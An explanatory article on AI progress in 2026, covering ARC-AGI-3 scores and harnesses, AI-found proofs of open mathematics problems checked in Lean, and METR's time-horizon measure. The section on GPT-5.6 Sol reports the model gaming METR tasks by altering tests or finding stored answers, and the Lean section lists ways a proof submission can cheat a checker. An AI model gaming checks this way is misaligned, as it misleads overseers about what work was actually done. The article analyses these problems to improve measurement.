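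Each game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to try actions, see what changes, guess how to win, and then plan a route through levels that combine the game's rules in increasingly hard ways. The games use no language and need no outside knowledge beyond basic concepts such as objects. *Schema* (2026), which tests its own game-playing method on the benchmark, lists 135 games: 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations, and 55 private ones for a competition.

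People with no preparation solved every game, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The score compares how many actions a model and a person need, and thinking between actions is free. For each level, it is

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person and a model each need 10 actions to finish a level, the model scores 1. With 20 actions it scores 0.25, and with 50 it scores 0.04. The score is the square of the ratio of human to model actions, so a model that tries everything until something works scores poorly. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has three levels weighted 1, 2 and 3, and a model matches the human on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 3. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) ÷ 6 = 25%, although it completed two of the three levels.

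A model could score 7.8% by finishing the early levels of many games, so a score is not the share of games that a model can solve. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto treats one model's 7.8% as that share and concludes that the model solves fewer than one game in ten.

Descriptions of the human baseline also differ. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it as the performance of the second-best of ten first-time players. By September, ARC Prize described it as the median number of actions among players who completed the level, out of about 500 members of the public. A median player is easier to beat than the second-best of ten. If ARC Prize changed its baseline, the earliest scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

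### From 0.50% to 30.16%

The best score at ARC-AGI-3's release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. The March version had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37% and Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later examined 160 recorded games by those two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July.

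ARC Prize credited Opus 5's gain to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. It also translated some of the puzzles into algebra.

The Decoder noted another possible cause of the gain. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games without using the real ones. Guanghan Ning, who keeps his own interactive puzzle games private, found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than ARC-AGI-3 showed. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. As with o1's results on disguised blocks, part of the ability seems tied to familiar material.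 Ning's test can't show what data Anthropic used, and Anthropic has not explained the gain.

### The two harnesses

On 29 July, five days after Opus 5's result, OpenAI argued that the test had understated what its own model could do. A model playing one of these games sends a separate request for each action, and its harness controls what it can still read from earlier requests. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every action and carries forward only what the model has written in its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning between actions and turning on compaction, which summarizes older material when the record gets too long.

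The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with these settings instead of 7.8%. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI claimed a tripling in its title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's case. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, but said general settings available to every customer were fair if the settings and cost were clearly reported. He also acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when each company uses different settings.

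The ban on purpose-built harnesses is well founded. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-written for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who wrote the harness had supplied the strategy, and it did not carry over to the unfamiliar game.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its maker's features for handling long sessions. For Astra, the harness used compaction and preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model writes before it acts.

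| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

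The model is the same under both harnesses, so the 37-point gap between the best scores comes from what it can remember. The Provider Adapter lets Astra remember the game so far, while the Standard harness leaves it with only a written note of the position and the plan before each move. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. Remembering the game evidently helped much more than thinking harder about each move. In the cases solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens, because the model did not have to keep working out the same things.

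The Provider Adapter score is the better evidence of whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game and plan its way through it, because the Standard score also measures how well it takes notes. Human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and OpenAI's customers can use the adapter's features. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. This view has some merit, because a task that lasts for days will outgrow any record a model can keep, and the model will then depend on its notes or summaries.

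Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web did this in its launch coverage and later corrected itself. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large rise for two months.

ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than models, even after models learned to finish the games. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand on the player's position, the rules and the next few moves. When ARC Prize separately let it run programs, Astra wrote small tools for each game, including a maze solver and a model of how the guards moved. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its software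 together.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The score does not count the computation a model does between moves.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, presented the 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. It quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize's own post called Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalization, but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. Work outside the benchmark rarely has any of these features.

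### Results since September

Several models now score at or near 100%. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a public table that runs to 20 November, GPT-6.2 has 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The table does not name the harness used for each score. Its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 is a Standard score, while its figures for OpenAI's newest models match the Provider Adapter scores, so the improvement looks much steeper than it does under either harness alone.

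*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology news site Paktechstan, gives Standard scores for three of the newer models: 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its adapter scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.5% for Gemini 4 Argon match ARC Prize's table. If its Standard scores are also right, the best like-for-like score rose from 0.50% to 81.2% in about eight months, and the companies rank differently depending on the harness.

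Most openly available models are still far behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in its October version, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. But on 4 December, ARC Prize announced that Tufa Labs had won its ARC-AGI-3 competition with a system that runs offline and scored 72.56%. The runner-up was 1.40 points behind, according to its team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Entrants could design their systems for the contest, so their scores reflect human engineering as well as the underlying model. The scores still suggest that software can make up for much of what an open model lacks. The paper that won the competition's research prize describes giving a model a complete history of what it has seen and done, which it can search with code.

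ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

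## New results in mathematics

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 knew how to finish every game before any model played it. Testing Altman's forecast that 2026 would "likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights requires harder problems, ones that nobody has solved. Mathematics has thousands of these, and experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, though they may disagree about whether it contains a new idea. Checkable answers also make mathematics convenient for training models such as DeepSeek-R1, so a model's results in mathematics may be much better than its results in other sciences.

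### Olympiad problems and FrontierMath

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, sets six problems that require written proofs, each worth 7 points. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its model had solved five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold that year. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth. Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, who worked on it, told Scientific American that this was also progress, because models tend to make up an answer when they don't have one.

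Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath to be much harder. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose authors already know the answers. When Epoch released 50 of them in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. The best score had risen to 48% by May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

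These scores come from two versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. A model can lose credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections may explain part of the jump from 48% to 97.6%, but they can't explain the earlier rise from 5% to 48%.

OpenAI's first big claim about unsolved problems was wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, by then its vice president of science, said GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had actually found solutions that others had already published.

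OpenAI had a much stronger result in May 2026, when an unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs of n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reported that the solution used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. If a novel insight is an idea that other researchers can use, Altman's forecast had come true by the spring.

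### What a Lean proof guarantees

Most of the later claims rest on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A person or a model writes the statement and every step of the argument, using definitions and theorems from a shared library called Mathlib. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier results or from Lean's axioms, its basic assumptions. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it.

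A careless check can still accept a Lean file that doesn't prove the intended result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes several ways to cheat. A submission might redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivially true, assume the result as an extra axiom, or switch off the kernel. Comparator, a tool from the non-profit that develops Lean, blocks all of these by requiring the statement to match a trusted copy exactly, allowing only Lean's three standard axioms, and running the whole proof through the kernel again.

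Comparator can't check whether the trusted copy matches what mathematicians meant. For example, Erdős problem 741 involves the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which has more than one definition. An AI system disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, while the question remains open under a third. Lean could correctly accept both results, but someone would still have to decide which definition Erdős intended.

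Lean also doesn't show whether a result is important or its proof original. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than writing it for people. The unit-distance disproof is 18 pages long, but its Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

### Epoch's test on Erdős problems

By August 2026, AI companies had announced several solutions to open problems without saying how often their systems had failed. In a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". He also pointed out that outsiders often don't know how much a solution cost or how much people helped.

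Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark meant to answer these complaints. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 that he considered difficult and significant from the 652 still unsolved. He included only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

A model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access, but it has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. To score, it must submit a Lean proof or disproof that Comparator accepts.

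GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra's budget was larger than Epoch intended because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and Epoch calculated its costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch later recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. Astra did not solve the other 65 problems even with nearly twice the planned budget.

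Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Astra solved five problems at least once across all attempts, including the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
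| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. Much of the money went on problems that Astra never solved, including 172 attempts on 56 of them. With more spending, Astra solved a few more problems, but it could not solve most of the list.

Problem 1 is the easiest to explain. Take a set of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked how small the largest number, N, can be. Powers of two give N = 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 8 for a set of four, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is only 7. He conjectured in 1931 that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ:

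N ≥ c × 2ⁿ, for some constant c greater than 0

The best earlier construction brought N down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that N can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes if the set is large enough, so no positive constant c satisfies N ≥ c × 2ⁿ for every set. Its proof doesn't show how large the set must be. Bloom found the argument easier to follow after restating it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points).

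The originality of these solutions is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. After a first look, they think Astra's four proofs of problem 126 contain three distinct arguments, which suggests that the model was not reproducing a single remembered proof. They also note that choosing a good question is often harder than answering it, and this benchmark supplies the questions.

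### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, a week after Epoch published those results, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best known in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, a breakdown called a singularity. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, as it does for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

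Clay's official version contains four statements, and proving any one of them settles the problem. Statements A and B claim that smooth flows stay smooth. Statements C and D claim that they can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force, such as stirring, to push the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof of C and D. It describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite. For a fluid of constant density, the equations balance these quantities at every point:

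outside force = acceleration + momentum carried by the flow + pressure gradient − viscosity

An infinite force would make the proof worthless, so the terms on the right, which grow without limit, must cancel precisely enough to keep the force on the left smooth.

OpenAI says it began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Its staff assigned groups of agents running a new, unreleased model to all the problems still open. About 100 agents first solved a related problem on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. By this account the mathematics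 came from the agents, but people chose the problems and decided which approach to pursue.

The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had just found a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the method, called forcing.

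OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It also said at first that it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said it had investigated and found that nothing Buckmaster typed into Codex could have affected the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have OpenAI's training data.

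On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check gives no assurance that the written proof is correct.

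Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model wrote them during an evaluation in which OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chat service.

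These numbers don't give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and one family can contain several. OpenAI released Lean versions of many proofs and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. It did not publish its prompts, so it is hard to tell how much guidance the model had, although OpenAI says most results came from one fixed procedure.

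The claims include the Unique Games Conjecture (a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately) and a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. OpenAI warns that some of the proofs without a Lean version could contain errors. It consulted an independent panel of mathematicians on how to release the work, but the panel has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

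Bloom chose the problems on his list before OpenAI released anything, which makes the list a useful check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. No one had a proof of any of them in August. The count includes the five that Astra solved for Epoch, and it doesn't measure what OpenAI's newer model would do on Epoch's budget. But the count shows that at least some of the manuscripts answer questions that mathematicians already considered important.

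At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many mathematicians complained that the AI companies published papers people could barely follow and were secretive about new results. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, said the companies were doing only part of the job.

### Yang–Mills and the Riemann Hypothesis

OpenAI had announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's work on two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that it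 is mathematically sound.

OpenAI gave this proof to five outside physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem. They do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not shared publicly, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called it a "very important milestone" but guessed that the second part was still far off.

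Alpöge made the most famous claim, about the Riemann Hypothesis, on 20 November. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a known set of trivial ones, has a real part of exactly one half. These zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from its expected value.

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved on earlier results about the problem but could not resolve it. Alpöge later published what he believed was a complete proof, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. He chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, according to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*.

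A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which number theorists had already examined. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, so a bug in any one of them is much less worrying. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

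However, mathematicians so far have only the certificate, and no one can yet explain why the proof works. Alpöge says he has not mastered the parts that Claude worked out, and he had not released the written version, which is more than 250,000 pages long. A system that helps settle the Riemann Hypothesis has clearly done something new, but mathematicians also want to know why a result is true.

Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper the same day, claiming a Navier–Stokes singularity with no outside force. They left out a file of numerical data that other mathematicians need to check a key step.

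### The disputed enzyme

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. According to Reuters, Anthropic said on 23 September that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported.

Laboratory work can test whether the enzymes do what Anthropic says, but not how much of the discovery was Claude's. Only a dated record of the group's exchanges with the model could show what the group told it and what it added. The same problem arises in mathematics, where Buckmaster's complaint about Navier–Stokes did not depend on whether the proof was correct. But a correct proof of an open problem at least shows that someone has solved it, and Bloom's list shows which problems were open beforehand.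 In the Copenhagen case, the unpublished findings may already have contained much of the answer, so the discovery is weak evidence that Claude can produce insights of its own.

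## METR's time horizon and the length of task a model can finish

A proof of an open problem is evidence of what a model can do at its best, often after many failed attempts, but not good evidence of whether the model could take over an ordinary day's work. The best-known measure of that ability is the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much AI models can do without supervision.

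A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model can keep working, and the model may finish them much sooner.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

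*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of problems in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from a minute to about 30 hours. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours each.

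| Time for a skilled person | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write the program |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

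METR hired people who had the right skills but didn't know the project, and collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR measured each task's length by the times of the people who succeeded. Agents then attempted the same tasks, and a program scored the results. Where a task allowed partial credit, the researchers set a pass mark.

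The last step turns these passes and failures into a horizon. Kwa and colleagues assumed that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here t is the time a person needs to finish the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope of the curve. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds by β. Software finds the h and β that best fit the model's results, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

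The curve uses the logarithm of time because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours. On this scale, the step from one minute to two counts as much as the step from eight hours to 16.

By this method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the 13 models in the paper, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. Horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long.

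### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. Its 50% horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

These two points determine the slope, and therefore the whole curve. Going from 27 minutes to 289 minutes takes log₂(289 ÷ 27) = 3.42 doublings. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0 over that range, so the slope β is 1.39 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling.

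| Predicted success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 43% | 8 hours |
| 30% | 20 hours |

The top row comes from dividing 4.60 by 0.41, which gives about 11.3 doublings. Halving 289 minutes that many times leaves about seven seconds. Taken literally, this result means Opus 4.5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks as short as picking a file from a list.

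That conclusion is unreliable because METR fitted the curve to results that mostly lie far from 99% success. To observe a 1% failure rate at a given length, METR would need hundreds of tasks of about that length, but it had only 170 across all lengths. The estimate also depends heavily on the curve's slope. If Opus 4.5 had followed the usual pattern, with an 80% horizon a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, the same calculation would give well over a minute instead of seven seconds.

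Models often fail short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. The instructions may be confusing or the scoring program may contain a mistake, and METR later removed or rewrote tasks for both reasons. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which makes the model look much less reliable on short work than it is. The multiple-choice questions among the shortest tasks don't involve tools or long sequences of actions, so they test a different skill from the longest tasks.

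Because the slope is shallow, the 50% horizon is uncertain when there are few long tasks. The original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. If all of them took exactly eight hours, Opus 4.5 should solve about six with its measured horizon and about nine with a true horizon of 20 hours. A difference of three tasks could easily be luck, which is why METR's upper limit for the model was more than 20 hours. METR said that limit was probably noise.

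### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurement (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table compares the two versions, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, TH1.1 |
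|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
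| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |

The intervals of neighbouring models overlap, so the table doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 was really better than GPT-5. But the growth over the whole period is clear. The horizon rose about 90-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, in less than three years.

The TH1.1 values down to Opus 4.5 date from January and are slightly too high for the newer models. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A full 20% reduction would lower Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 to 256 minutes, still well inside its interval.

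The new tasks also changed the estimated pace of progress.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

After METR added tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 barely changed because it kept the old values for the three models from before 2023. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 became about 20% shorter, mainly because the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. The apparent acceleration therefore depends partly on which tasks METR added.

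A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year. At 131 days it grows about sevenfold, and at 89 days about 17-fold. The 89-day estimate is based on the shortest period and the fewest models.

METR changed the software that runs the agents at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, and GPT-4o also did better with Vivaria. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, so the software seems to have had a much smaller effect on TH1.1 than the choice of tasks.

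Progress appears to have stayed close to the faster rates, based on the two latest readings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours about 14 months later. That is about four doublings, or one every three and a half months. Doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about four hours.

### When a model passes almost everything

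METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if its suite includes both tasks the model solves and tasks it fails. By early 2026, the suite had few tasks left that the newest models failed. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave this as the reason the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The central estimate of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. David Rein of METR also stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

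A single long task can noticeably change a model's estimated horizon. With the slope from the worked example, passing one more of 31 long tasks raises the success rate by about 3 percentage points and the horizon by about 25%. With only 14 long tasks, one more success would raise the horizon by about 60%. These figures are rough because the real fit also uses the short tasks. *How to game the METR plot* raises the related concern that a model can raise its horizon a great deal by passing the longest tasks through luck or overfitting, which means training so closely on similar problems that the skill doesn't carry over to others.

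People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, so METR also had to estimate the length of the other 26. If those estimates are too high by some factor, the horizons of the newest models are too high by about the same factor, while those of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are barely affected.

METR described readings above 16 hours as unreliable on this suite, so it gave a lower limit for Mythos Preview. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reported the same caution about noise. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases, so a model's absence from the page is not evidence about its ability.

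### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised another difficulty in June 2026 by cheating on some tasks. An agent cheats when it gets the scoring program to register a pass without doing the intended work, for instance by changing the test or finding a stored answer. METR can count such an attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. The choice made so much difference that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol three time horizons and did not consider them robust.

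To see how the spread arises, suppose a model attempts 31 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves 15 honestly, cheats on six and fails ten, and its curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's.

| Treatment of the six cheating attempts | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 15 of 31, or 48% | 14 hours |
| Leave out | 15 of 25, or 60% | 32 hours |
| Count as successes | 21 of 31, or 68% | 57 hours |

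The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the longest horizon is four times the shortest.

Counting cheating as success is the hardest choice to defend, since nobody would accept the work. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated assumes that it would have solved those tasks as often as the others. A model probably cheats more on tasks it can't solve, and if so, leaving them out makes it look better than it is. Counting them as failures may underrate the model's skill if it could have done some of the tasks honestly. But this is the most useful choice for someone deciding whether to hand work to the model, because an agent that fakes the result has not finished the task.

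### The longer tasks of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The report covers publicly available models and concentrates on skills that matter for AI research. It introduces a suite called TH2, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

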